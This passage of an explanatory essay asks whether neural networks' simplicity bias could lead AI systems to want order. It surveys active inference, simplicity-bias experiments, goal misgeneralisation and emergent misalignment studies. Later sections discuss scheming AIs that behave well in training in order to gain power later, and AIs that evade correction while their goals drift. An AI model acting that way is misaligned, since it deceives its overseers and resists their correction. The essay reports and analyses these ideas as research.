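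The more popular method uses expected free energy, which can favour matching the preferred distribution over getting the most preferred outcome. Suppose the robot's preference is 0.7 for tidy and 0.3 for untidy, and it chooses the action with the lowest score. One action guarantees a tidy room and scores 0.51 bits. Another leaves a 30% chance of an untidy room. If that 30% is pure noise, the second action scores 0.88 bits and the robot chooses the first. But if it comes from a hidden fact that the robot would discover by looking, the 0.88 bits of information gained are subtracted from the score. The second action then scores 0 and the robot chooses it, even though the chance of a tidy room is the same as before.

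Gottwald and Braun also dispute the claim that perception and action minimise the same quantity. In the popular formulation, a plan's score depends on the agent's current beliefs, so changing those beliefs also changes the target the agent is trying to fit. Most implementations avoid this by using one free energy for perception and another for action, which Gottwald and Braun regard as a design choice. Such agents can still work, but the criticism weakens the argument that wanting follows automatically from predicting, because in these algorithms a designer connects the two.

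Five years later, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) came to a similar view in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. They say that active inference agents generally can't learn what they should do, so someone has to specify their preferences in advance, which amounts to designing a reward function.

They also tested how the shape of a preference affects behaviour. Their agents had to get from one corner of a three-by-three grid to the opposite corner. A hard preference put almost all the probability on the goal tile, while a soft one spread it over several tiles according to their distance from the goal. Some agents also had a different preference for each step, which marked out a route. All ten agents with hard preferences and a marked route reached the goal every time from the eighth episode onward. Agents without a route learned more slowly and made more mistakes, but found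 all six shortest paths.

The agents without a route sometimes rated plans that missed the goal above plans that reached it. Suppose a hard preference gives the goal tile a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. An agent that knows it will be on a particular wrong tile is 6.64 bits away from its preference, measured by D. An agent that has no idea where it will be gives each tile a probability of 1/9 and is only 2.75 bits away. A familiar four-step path to the goal crosses three wrong tiles and totals about 20 bits, while four steps of complete ignorance total about 11. The agent therefore favors plans whose results it doesn't know, apart from any effect of the information-gain term. So even a strong preference for an orderly state would not guarantee that such an agent went straight to it.

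### Whether beliefs and desires remain separate

If a desire were only a prediction held with high precision, it would be hard to explain why people work against some of their own predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may take less cash to limit herself. Sun and Firestone argue that if predictions were self-fulfilling, her expectation should make her drink more. Expecting a stock-market crash also doesn't make people try to cause one.

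Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, describe a related problem in explaining how someone reaches for a mug. On the pure prediction account, the brain predicts that the hand is already at the mug, and reflexes move the arm until this is true. Suppose the hand is 40 centimetres away, and the brain gives the prediction 90% of the weight and the senses 10%. It then estimates that the hand has only 4 centimetres left to go. Giving the prediction more weight gives the evidence less, so the same state can't both drive the movement and track it accurately. Yet people correct their movement when something disturbs their reach, so they must be perceiving where the hand is while wanting it somewhere else. Yon and colleagues also mention people with drug addictions who expect no pleasure from a drug but still feel compelled to take it.

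Recent versions of active inference avoid much of this difficulty by storing beliefs and preferences separately. Wilson and colleagues say that the theory explicitly preserves the distinction, so an agent can believe that a room is untidy and want to see a tidy one. Friston co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 reply that found no essential difference between desires and predictions. The two statements are compatible if beliefs and desires are both represented as probabilities but play different roles, though this claim is less radical than the one that drew the criticism.

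Simulations in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) support the separation. Researchers made agents prioritise a bodily need either by raising the precision of the relevant signals or by strengthening the preference. Precision changed the evidence that agents received and how they used it, while preference changed which outcomes they sought. The two still affected each other through experience. An agent committed to one need visited a narrower range of bodily states and learned less about the others. An agent that preferred order could likewise learn little about disorder because it would rarely encounter it.

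### Where a simplicity bias would fit

One experiment comes close to making agents want what they have experienced most often. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) first let agents learn a model of a simulated frozen lake. They then fixed the network's weights, removed all reward and started the agents with no preference for any state. After each episode, an agent increased its preference for the states it had experienced. In a simplified version with two places, each place starts with a count of 1. After eight visits to the first place, the counts are 9 and 1, so the agent prefers the first by 0.9 to 0.1. This makes the agent likely to return and raise the count again.

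The agents settled into a small part of the lake when it stayed the same, but they remained uncertain about their preferences and kept exploring when Sajid and colleagues kept rearranging it. Nobody had rewarded the agents for staying in familiar places, but the researchers had written the rule that copied experience into the agents' preferences. Without that rule, the agents could have had the same model of the lake and no attachment to any part of it.

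A simplicity bias is even less like a preference than those counts were. It favours some hypotheses over others, whereas a prior preference favours some observations and helps to score plans. As with the handshake robot, something has to connect the expectation to action. Evolution may have made that connection in animals, and a designer makes it in active inference software. Under the theory, a bias could therefore act as a desire, but the theory gives no reason to think that an ordinary trained network's bias does. Such a network has no component labelled as its preferences, and only experiments could show whether training had built something equivalent.

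## What the simplicity bias of neural networks acts on

Most experiments on simplicity bias use networks that label images or compute small logical functions. Researchers give a network a task that several functions could solve, then check which one it learned. The bias can be very strong, but its strength depends on the network's design, the training method and the amount of data.

### Networks with random weights

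In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied what neural networks compute before training. Their network took seven binary inputs and gave one binary output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. If every function were equally likely, ten billion networks with random weights would almost certainly compute ten billion different functions.

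Instead, some functions appeared repeatedly. According to a curve that fits the frequencies well, the most common function appears about once in 89 networks, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. The common functions were all simple, meaning that their lists of 128 outputs compressed well. The researchers found the same tendency in a larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs.

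If training picks more or less at random among the weights that fit the data, as Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed, it will usually find a simple function too. This would explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still predict new cases well, provided the correct function is simple. When the researchers made the correct function more complex, their network's predictions got worse.

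Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result of this kind for deep networks with continuous weights. They studied a learner that picks its weights uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the training data. Nobody could run this learner in practice, but it is useful because its rule for choosing weights ignores simplicity. It will still probably predict new cases well if a much smaller network could fit the data.

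A large network can contain a small one in a huge number of ways. For example, many of its weights can vary freely if the units they feed into have almost no effect on the output. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of examples the learner needs grows with w × d × W × D, where w and d are the width and depth of the small network and W and D those of the large one. For a small network 10 units wide and 3 layers deep inside a large one 1,000 wide and 10 deep, this product is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. On this account, training favors simple functions because more settings of the weights produce them.

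### Relying on the simplest feature

The simplicity bias of trained networks can be extreme. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made datasets in which every example had 50 features, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. A single cut along the first feature separated the two classes. Along each of the other 49, the classes lay in five alternating bands, so separating them took four cuts.

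The networks used only the first of the 50 features. When the researchers shuffled its values among the examples, performance fell to chance, but shuffling the other 49 made essentially no difference. The networks also relied only on the simpler feature in pictures that had a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph below. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck, and the networks used only the digit.

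Shah and colleagues then made the simplest feature less reliable, so that it could predict the right label at most 95% of the time, while the others still allowed 100%. The networks kept relying on the simplest feature, which made them less accurate. Combining several networks or training on deliberately altered examples didn't fix this. However, the researchers designed these datasets to expose the bias, and they only conjecture that it is as extreme elsewhere.

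### How more data changes what a network learns

Marty and colleagues use the minimum description length principle to predict when a network will give up a simple feature for a better one. As with the line and the curve, the simpler option wins until there is enough data to pay for the more complex one. Suppose a shortcut has a fixed cost of 10 bits and leaves 0.3 bits of error per label, while a better feature has a fixed cost of 200 bits and leaves 0.05. Over N examples, their totals are equal when

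10 + 0.3N = 200 + 0.05N,

which gives N = 760. Above 760 examples, the more complex feature is the cheaper one.

To test this, the researchers measured how complex a feature is for a real network. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up how much worse the predictions were during learning than at the end. If a network takes 400 examples to learn a feature, and its loss on those examples averages 0.5 bits above its final loss, the feature's complexity is 200 bits. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network learns it quickly.

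The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. In one version, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer, while its colour did so 75% of the time. Networks trained on few examples relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape instead.

In another version, shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time, and colour alone was useless because its link to the label reversed in half the images. A pattern of pixels along the right-hand edge showed which images were reversed, but a network had to memorise 100 arbitrary patterns to use it. Colour and pattern together predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but switched to colour and the patterns when trained on more. With more data, they therefore learned a more complicated function, which would fail on images with new patterns.

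Marty and colleagues varied the reliability of the features and the number of patterns, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted switching points and those of trained networks. The trained networks switched between features gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch. The experiments used small networks and features that were easy to separate. The theory also relies on networks' own learning curves, so it can predict which feature a network will use only after someone has measured how fast the network learns each one.

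Shah and colleagues' unreliable feature is harder to explain this way. The network should eventually use the banded features, unless encoding them takes more bits than they save on a training set of that size.

The account may also explain why it helps to train a network on varied data before giving it a particular task. After that earlier training, the network needs fewer additional bits to describe the better feature. If the number falls from 200 to 50, the network switches to that feature at 160 examples instead of 760.

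### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, usually makes networks predict better. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that a network needs larger or more numerous weights to compute a function whose shortest program is longer, which may help explain the improvement.

Suppose each weight must be a whole multiple of some smallest step. Square the weights, measured in those steps, and add them up. If K is the Kolmogorov complexity of a function, the smallest total with which a network can compute it is approximately

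K / log₂ K,

and the ratio between the two quantities approaches 1 as K grows. For a program of about a million bits (2²⁰, to be exact) the formula gives roughly 52,000, which would mean 52,000 weights of one step each and zeros everywhere else.

Musat proves this in both directions. You can turn a network into a program by listing its non-zero weights and their positions. Conversely, a network can store any program in its pattern of zero and non-zero weights, and use a comparatively small circuit to read and run it. The logarithm appears because a weight's position among all possible positions records many more bits than the few recorded by its size.

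The approximation is good only for very long programs. In Musat's construction, storing a million-bit program would take about 387,000 non-zero weights, over seven times what the formula gives. The theorem also requires a network that can apply the same layers as many times as it needs and has unlimited working memory, so it doesn't cover ordinary networks with a fixed number of layers.

The theorem describes the best possible network and does not show that training would find it. Weight decay pushes toward small weights, but it could leave a network far from the smallest total. The strength of the weight decay also has to suit the complexity of the task. The theorem also does not explain what Valle Pérez and colleagues saw in random networks. When Musat drew the weights of larger and larger looped networks independently at random, either hardly any of the networks had small totals or hardly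 any produced an output.

### Choices that strengthen or weaken the bias

Each unit in a network adds up its inputs and passes the total through an activation function. A common one, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave networks random weights and drew the resulting functions as greyscale images. ReLU networks produced smooth images regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. When sine waves or the S-shaped tanh function replaced ReLU, the images became much more intricate as depth and weight size increased.

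Other standard components also matter. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept the functions simple. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, stopped large weights from making them more complex. The researchers also built a network with no bias toward smooth functions. With random weights, it produced images that looked like static. It could be trained but was practically useless. So the bias isn't inherent in neural networks, but networks without any such bias are unlikely to be widely used.

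In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues later searched for the best activation function for each of more than 20 datasets. For image classification, they found little improvement over ReLU. In other areas, the simplicity bias hurt performance. On 16 tabular datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split data using a series of yes-or-no questions. Networks with the new activation functions learned more complex functions and closed the gap.

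The researchers also repeated the test with images that combined digits and photographs. A ReLU network relied only on the digits. An activation function chosen to counter this shifted the network toward the photographs, but with enough further training it came to rely mainly on the digits again.

The training method can also change the bias. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, a fast training method used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4. Ordinary gradient descent tends to learn the strongest pattern in the data first and then the weaker ones. Muon adjusts each training step so that the network learns strong and weak patterns at the same rate, which removes this form of simplicity bias.

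One of their experiments had seven sources of input and seven kinds of output, with the same simple rule connecting every input to every output. The networks saw only 14 of the 49 pairings in training. Gradient descent found the shared rule and got the other 35 right, while a simplified version of Muon memorised the 14. But losing the bias sometimes helped. When the researchers added a misleading pixel to pictures of digits, gradient descent coped better than Muon if the pixel was faint, but worse if it was bright.

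Most of these networks were small. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* measured the bias in CLIP, a family of larger models that match images with text. The researchers compared how much a model's output responded to changes in an image's broad shapes and to changes in its fine detail. Smoothing one model's activation function raised the ratio of the first response to the second from 1.59 to 2.42, almost entirely because the model responded less to detail. Models with a stronger bias did better on unfamiliar kinds of images but were worse at resisting small changes designed to fool them.

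### Simple for a network and simple for people

A rule can be short to state but hard for a neural network to learn. ReLU networks often memorise the training examples for rules like "add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 27" long before they can apply the rule to new examples. Teney and colleagues found a wave-shaped activation function that let a network learn this addition task about ten times faster. They also searched for a single activation function to use on 22 arithmetic and similar tasks, and the one they found raised the average score from 19.9% to 61.5%. The score reflected accuracy on the hard tasks and speed of learning on the easy ones. Changing the activation function didn't change the length of the rules, so the bias toward simple functions in ReLU networks can't just be a bias toward short rules.

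Bayesian statistics gives another reason to distinguish simplicity from length. In Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which extends Bayesian methods to models such as neural networks, the penalty for complexity is λ log₂ N bits, where N is the number of examples and λ is the learning coefficient. In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters in use, so with a million examples each parameter adds about 10 bits to the penalty.

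Neural networks are not ordinary in this sense, and some of their parameters can add fewer bits. For an example with computer programs, suppose a machine occasionally misreads one symbol of a program. If a single misreading can change the answer, that symbol adds up to 1/2 to λ. If the program still gives the right answer after s misreadings, the symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2). A symbol that tolerates two misreadings therefore adds at most 5 bits instead of 10. The theory can thus favour a program that corrects its own errors over an equally long and equally accurate one that doesn't. How closely gradient descent follows this theory remains unclear.

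*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* questions whether simplicity explains good predictions at all. Classical theorems guarantee that a learner's success on training data will carry over to new data if the learner chooses from a limited class of functions. The guarantee depends on how flexibly the whole class can fit arbitrary data, not on whether each function is simple. A short list of very complicated functions has the same guarantee as an equally short list of simple ones. Conversely, the waves sin(αx) differ only in the number α, but as a class they are too flexible for any guarantee.

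Modern networks can fit even random labels, so these theorems don't explain their success. The usual explanation is that training picks a simple function from the many that fit. The paper reports no known theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function, as such, with good predictions. Madhow and Wang's later result doesn't remove the difficulty, because it assumes that a small network can explain the data. That assumption may often hold, perhaps because the world follows simple laws or because the way people collect and sort data leaves simple patterns in them. In either case, the data are simple before the network starts learning.

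### From functions to states of the world

These results all concern the function from a network's inputs to its outputs. None of the experiments measured a preference about the state of the world or gave the networks a chance to show one. Shah and colleagues' networks relied on digits because digits were easy to tell apart, but the networks could not add digits to the pictures. The experiments therefore do not show whether an agent that could act would come to value order because it was useful.

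An agent's behaviour is also a function, from what it observes to what it does, so a simplicity bias can affect it. But simple behaviour need not produce a simple world. The simplest function for a household robot is to always do nothing. "Push over anything that is standing up" is also simple. Shelving books alphabetically takes a much longer description, because the robot has to read and compare the titles. By itself, a bias toward simple functions would be more likely to produce an idle or destructive robot than a tidy one.

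The influence of the bias also shrinks as evidence accumulates, so a network trained on a billion examples will learn a complicated function if the data require one. The bias matters most when two functions predict the training data equally well. More data of the same kind can't distinguish them, so a 10-bit difference in complexity favours the simpler one as much after a billion examples as after ten. Two goals can also fit an agent's training equally well, and researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when the agent learns the one its designers didn't intend.

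## Whether simplicity bias decides which goals a model learns

A simplicity bias could make a model more likely to learn goals with short descriptions, whether or not those goals involve order. People sometimes mistake this for the stronger claim that simplicity itself becomes the goal, which has less support. It is still unclear how much the bias determines which goals a model learns.

### Goals that coincide during training

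In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. This can happen even when designers reward the agent correctly. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a grid with apples, shields and monsters. Agents gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point each time a monster attacked them. A shield earned no points, but it destroyed the next monster that attacked.

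Some agents were trained only in 25-step episodes, where monsters were nearly always present and shields were nearly always useful. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes, which had seen the grid without monsters, mostly stopped collecting shields once the monsters were gone.

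"Collect shields" has a shorter description than "collect shields while there are monsters". The result is also the closest experimental match to the robot that tidies empty rooms, because the agents kept pursuing a means after it had stopped being useful. But goal misgeneralisation is defined by behaviour alone, so an agent can show it without representing a goal or wanting anything. The experiment also doesn't show whether the habit would have survived further training in longer episodes.

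In another grid world, with room for ten trees, an agent earned 1 point for each tree it chopped down. New trees grew faster when more were standing. The chance of a new one at each step was about 29% with nine trees left, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The agent could earn the most by chopping less when trees were scarce.

The agent learned continuously, with no separate test phase. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything. As it improved, it cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the grid it ran in, and then received almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last three trees alone, and later to chop freely only when at least seven were standing.

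So the agent learned something like "chop every tree" before "chop a tree if at least seven are standing", as we would expect if it were biased toward simple goals. Shah, Varma and colleagues explain the order differently. While the agent was clumsy, it always earned more reward by getting better at chopping, so it had no reason to hold back. It may have learned the "chop every tree" goal first partly because that goal was simpler than others that fitted this experience, but it gave the goal up once it had enough evidence against it.

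A little evidence during training can be enough to teach a model the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, where the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of each level. The agent learned to run to the end and typically ignored a coin placed halfway. When Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin scattered over the last fifth of the level during training, the agents learned to collect it anywhere. "Get the coin" is also a fairly simple goal, so simplicity bias may have favored it once the training levels ruled out "go right".

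Simplicity can also favour a goal that earns less reward. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), a learner can prefer a simpler policy to the best one if the simpler policy's lower complexity makes up for the lost reward. In an experiment with a simplified version of one of Langosco and colleagues' environments, an agent eventually learned to seek a piece of cheese, but stopping training early would have left it with a different aim. The paper suggests that one policy of gaining resources or control might be simpler to represent than many policies for particular environments. A habit of keeping things in order might save complexity in the same way, if order helped in most of the environments.

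The training objective also affects which goal a model learns. Suppose a simple goal earns full reward on 999 levels out of 1,000 and nothing on the last, where the intended goal would earn 1. The average shortfall is only 0.001, which a bias toward simplicity could easily outweigh, but the shortfall on the worst level is 1. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average reward, but not when it minimises the worst expected shortfall. In experiments, existing methods based on the second objective were more resistant to misgeneralisation, although they didn't always find the policy that the theorem requires.

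### When the broad lesson is easier to learn

Language models can also learn something much broader than their training examples. Fine-tuning is further training on a small dataset. Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Experts surveyed before the effect became known failed to predict it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) used emergent misalignment to study why a model learns the broad lesson when a narrow one would do, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*.

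The researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They tried to limit the bad behavior to medical questions by mixing in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. The general misalignment disappeared completely only when they reduced the bad advice to a twelfth of the examples, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

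They succeeded by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers outside medicine. The penalty was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, which measures how much their output probabilities differ. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, the model could seem harmless outside medicine but become broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made.

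Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow and broad solutions, using three kinds of small addition to one layer of the model. To measure efficiency, they scaled each learned change up and down and recorded the error on the medical data. The broad solution reached a lower error with a smaller change. To measure stability, they replaced a learned change x with

√(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is noise at right angles to x, and ε sets the amount of noise. With ε at 0.6, for example, 0.8 of the original change remains. At every level of noise, the error rose more for the narrow solution. When the researchers removed the penalty from a narrowly misaligned model and went on training, it became broadly misaligned.

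The smaller change suggests that the broad solution is simpler for the model. A model that always gives bad advice doesn't have to check whether the question is medical. But the broad solution also fitted the training data better, so inductive bias alone doesn't explain the result.

A faulty test for medical questions could explain the better fit. Suppose the narrow model recognises 98% of them and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, but misses the other 2% and gives it 0.01. Its average surprise is

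0.98 × 0.15 + 0.02 × 6.64 ≈ 0.28 bits.

A broad model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.85 has an average surprise of 0.23 bits. It scores better than a narrow model that gives the bad answer a higher probability on average but occasionally misses a medical question, because the scoring penalises rare misses heavily. This is only a conjecture, and it is odd that a language model would miss medical questions, since they are usually easy to recognise.

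### How much depends on the model and the data

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a less harmful solution without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate (the size of each training step) rose and fell. Runs that learned the financial data better generally became more misaligned. On the largest set of test questions, when one run had both lower training error and better broad alignment than another, its alignment score was higher by at most about 2 points out of 100. This fits the finding that the narrow solution is hard to reach, though all the runs may have ended at the same solution.

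The model's internal activity before fine-tuning explained 20–50% of the variation in how misaligned its answers to different questions later became. So what a model has already learned helps determine how the effects of new training spread. But the earlier model doesn't determine everything, because misalignment also spread differently with different training data.

Another of their results does not fit well with the idea that models learn a simple rule of general badness. Fine-tuning on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions on a public website also produced some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted answers produced more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning might partly overwrite a model's earlier safety training, so some of the broad misalignment may come from forgetting that training.

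Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misalignment spreads more to questions that resemble the training data. They measured how close 822 questions were to the fine-tuning examples in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model tended to give less harmful answers to more distant questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. When the researchers rewrote the training examples in another format but kept the content, for instance by turning medical advice into computer code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

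Li and colleagues' results also count against a single simple representation of badness. Soligo and colleagues found that models with different harmful training converged on the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, but found that the direction from insecure code was nearly unrelated to the medical one. Removing a medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

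Even the length of the responses can matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

How easily a model learns a lesson therefore depends on the concepts it already has and on details of the data that people would consider irrelevant. One dataset that causes emergent misalignment consists of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on a harmless taste can thus affect unrelated behaviour. These experiments measured only how harmful the models' answers were. A further experiment could test whether training a model to praise tidy desks makes it favour order elsewhere.

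### What a simpler goal would save

Alignment researchers say an AI schemes if it behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Some of them expect simplicity bias to favour schemers. Almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, so training could produce a schemer with a very simple goal, whereas an AI that really wants what its designers want may need a complicated one. Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments*, part of a report on scheming, estimates how much simpler a schemer's goal could be. His estimate applies equally to a goal of keeping the world orderly.

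He starts with the cost of a concept like honesty. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that include its weights, and uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts of this kind. Each concept then takes no more than

10,000,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,000,000

parameters on average. If the simplest goal needed only one parameter, choosing it over honesty would save 999,999, about a millionth of the model.

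The real saving would be much smaller, because a capable model needs a concept of honesty whatever its goal is. The goal itself only requires a label that marks one of the model's existing concepts as the thing to pursue. Even if the model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, a 50-bit label could pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal would save at most about 50 parameters, or one part in twenty billion. Carlsmith offers this as an aid to intuition and doubts that real models store their goals so neatly.

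Whether 50 parameters could matter depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith thinks the most plausible reason is that simpler methods leave more parameters for other tasks, in which case freeing 50 makes a negligible difference. But if training is more like drawing weights at random and keeping those that fit, each extra bit needed to specify a goal could halve its chance of being learned. Fifty bits would then reduce that chance by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The experiments on networks with random weights give some support to this second explanation, but they measured the complexity of small functions, so we can't infer from them how many bits a label takes inside a large model.

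If simplicity bias is strong and "maximise hydrogen" happens to be the simplest long-term goal, an AI trained only to collect gold coins might end up wanting hydrogen. An AI could come to want order in the same way, even if order had never been useful to it. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions and thinks training is more likely to produce goals related to what mattered in training, such as gold or curiosity. If concepts that mattered in training are easier to turn into goals, the model is also more likely to learn the intended goal.

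He also points out that a reason for favouring simple beliefs may not apply to goals. Simple theories often predict well because many patterns in the world are simple. But unless there are moral facts to discover, there is no true goal for a simple one to approximate. Training could still favour simple goals as a side effect, but not because they were more accurate. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be very small. The extra reasoning that scheming requires could also cancel it out.

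### Whether there is a goal to simplify

Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope reject the argument more completely. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they say that anyone who appeals to simplicity must first define it. If "simple" just means "likely", calling a goal simple gives no reason to expect it. If it refers to the known biases of neural networks, they think the evidence counts against scheming. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape.

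They also offer a parody of the argument from simplicity. A network could memorise its training examples and follow a very simple rule everywhere else, such as always giving the same answer. If simplicity decided what networks learn, they should do this instead of learning patterns that carry over to new cases, and usually they don't. The parody is weaker than it looks, because such a network would also need a way to tell training examples from everything else, so a function that follows one pattern throughout may well be simpler overall.

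They mainly object to the idea that a network has a separate part for its goal, which training could fill with one goal or another. They expect such a part to be rare, because a network that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its present one. They think an AI learns many habits that depend on context, and people describe the result as a goal when that is convenient. Simplicity bias would then act on the habits, and would have no list of goals from which to pick the shortest.

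Belrose and Pope add that even an explicit internal score may be a poor guide to what a system does. A hospital program might generate many plans for an operation and pick the one that a second program rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which the staff keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. They take this to show that a system can search hard for a high score without pursuing the corresponding goal cleverly. The example also shows how a system could keep a room clean without valuing cleanliness.

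Several commenters on the essay reply that counting possible goals and weighing them by simplicity are two forms of the same argument. Properly weighted, the count predicts that networks will generalise, but it may still predict goals that people wouldn't want. In May 2026, the post *counting arguments in ai safety* restated the argument that only a tiny share of possible goals is compatible with human survival. Counting is little help in predicting whether a model will learn a preference for order, since nobody has shown that orderly goals make up a large share of the simple ones.

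### How a simple goal can lead to an orderly world

Like the titanium cube-maker, an AI with a simple goal and enough power could leave the world orderly as a by-product. Yudkowsky uses "squiggles" to mean the tiny objects, worthless to people, that such an AI might make in vast numbers.

The copies arise because the goal adds up value across objects. Suppose an AI scores one point for every object of a certain kind. From a tonne of titanium it can make a million one-gram cubes or a trillion one-microgram cubes. If both sizes count, it will make the small ones, and it will use the same best design everywhere. Arbital gives the example of an agent that values only happiness and fills the world with brains set to maximum happiness.

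A goal with diminishing returns leads to a different result. Suppose the score is √a + √b, where a and b are the amounts of material used for two kinds of object. With 100 units of material, making only one kind scores 10, while dividing the material equally scores 2√50 ≈ 14.1, so the AI makes both kinds. The same holds if an object's value depends on what is around it, as a library book's value may depend on the library's other books.

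One argument for expecting squiggles is that more intelligent systems compress their knowledge more and will compress their goals along with it. A goal is especially simple if its value is a sum over small regions of space, because the AI can score each region without considering the others. Training might not prevent the change, because an AI that behaved well only to avoid correction would keep behaving the same way while its goal became simpler.

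Greater intelligence probably does not lead to simpler goals. Dogs have more complicated goals than single-celled organisms, and people have more complicated goals than dogs. Intelligence may shorten the description of any one thing, but it also allows a mind to represent and want more things. Good compression is also supposed to preserve what matters, so an AI that simplified its goal until it wanted something else would have served its original goal badly.

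People also disagree about whether simple goals lead to simple worlds. An AI with the simple goal of filling the universe with cubes might have to travel between galaxies, master nuclear fusion and defeat rival civilisations, which would look extremely complicated. But something that looks complicated can still have a short description, since a short program can draw an endlessly intricate picture.

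Suppose a program of 2,000 bits can list every possible arrangement of the available matter, and a program of 500 bits can score each arrangement. Instructions to pick the highest score add another 300 bits, so the whole description takes 2,800 bits, however large the universe is. The program might never finish in practice, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on running time. So if one or more arrangements are best, at least one of them has a short description.

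If several arrangements score equally well, the program can always pick the first on its list, but a real AI will produce whichever is convenient, which may be a different one. The agent that wants hard drives full of fresh coin tosses would be just as satisfied if every toss came up heads, but that won't happen. An AI that makes cubes might similarly leave them wherever it made them. Recording the positions of a trillion scattered cubes at 100 bits each takes 10¹⁴ bits, even though one short description of a cube covers them all. Describing the factories and the ruins of rival civilisations would take even more bits. The cubes would end up in neat rows only if close packing let the AI make more of them.

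### Telling a cube-maker from a lover of order

One could test for this difference by offering the AI a choice between 1,000 cubes in a random heap and 999 in a perfect grid, where the arrangement has no effect on how many cubes it can make later. An AI that wants only cubes will choose the heap, while one that values order for its own sake enough to give up a cube will choose the grid. Offering a grid with ten or a hundred fewer cubes than the heap would show how much it values order.

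A test should also put the AI in a room with loose books but no cubes or titanium. An AI that only wants to make cubes would have no reason to straighten the books unless they were in its way. An AI with a general preference for order would line them up, and would like identical spheres as much as identical cubes.

The method is the same as moving the coin in CoinRun. While the coin lay at the end of the level, an agent seeking the coin behaved the same as one seeking the end, and moving the coin showed which goal the agent was pursuing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes a more formal version. The researchers recorded an agent's movements around a grid and calculated whether they fitted better with an agent seeking a particular square or with a mechanical device that had no goal. This distinguished an agent whose goal was the wrong square from one that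 had merely lost its way. For a cube-maker, the candidate goals would have to include both the number of cubes and the length of the shortest description of the scene, which researchers would have to estimate, for instance from the size of a compressed file.

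## What agents do when rewarded for predictable or novel surroundings

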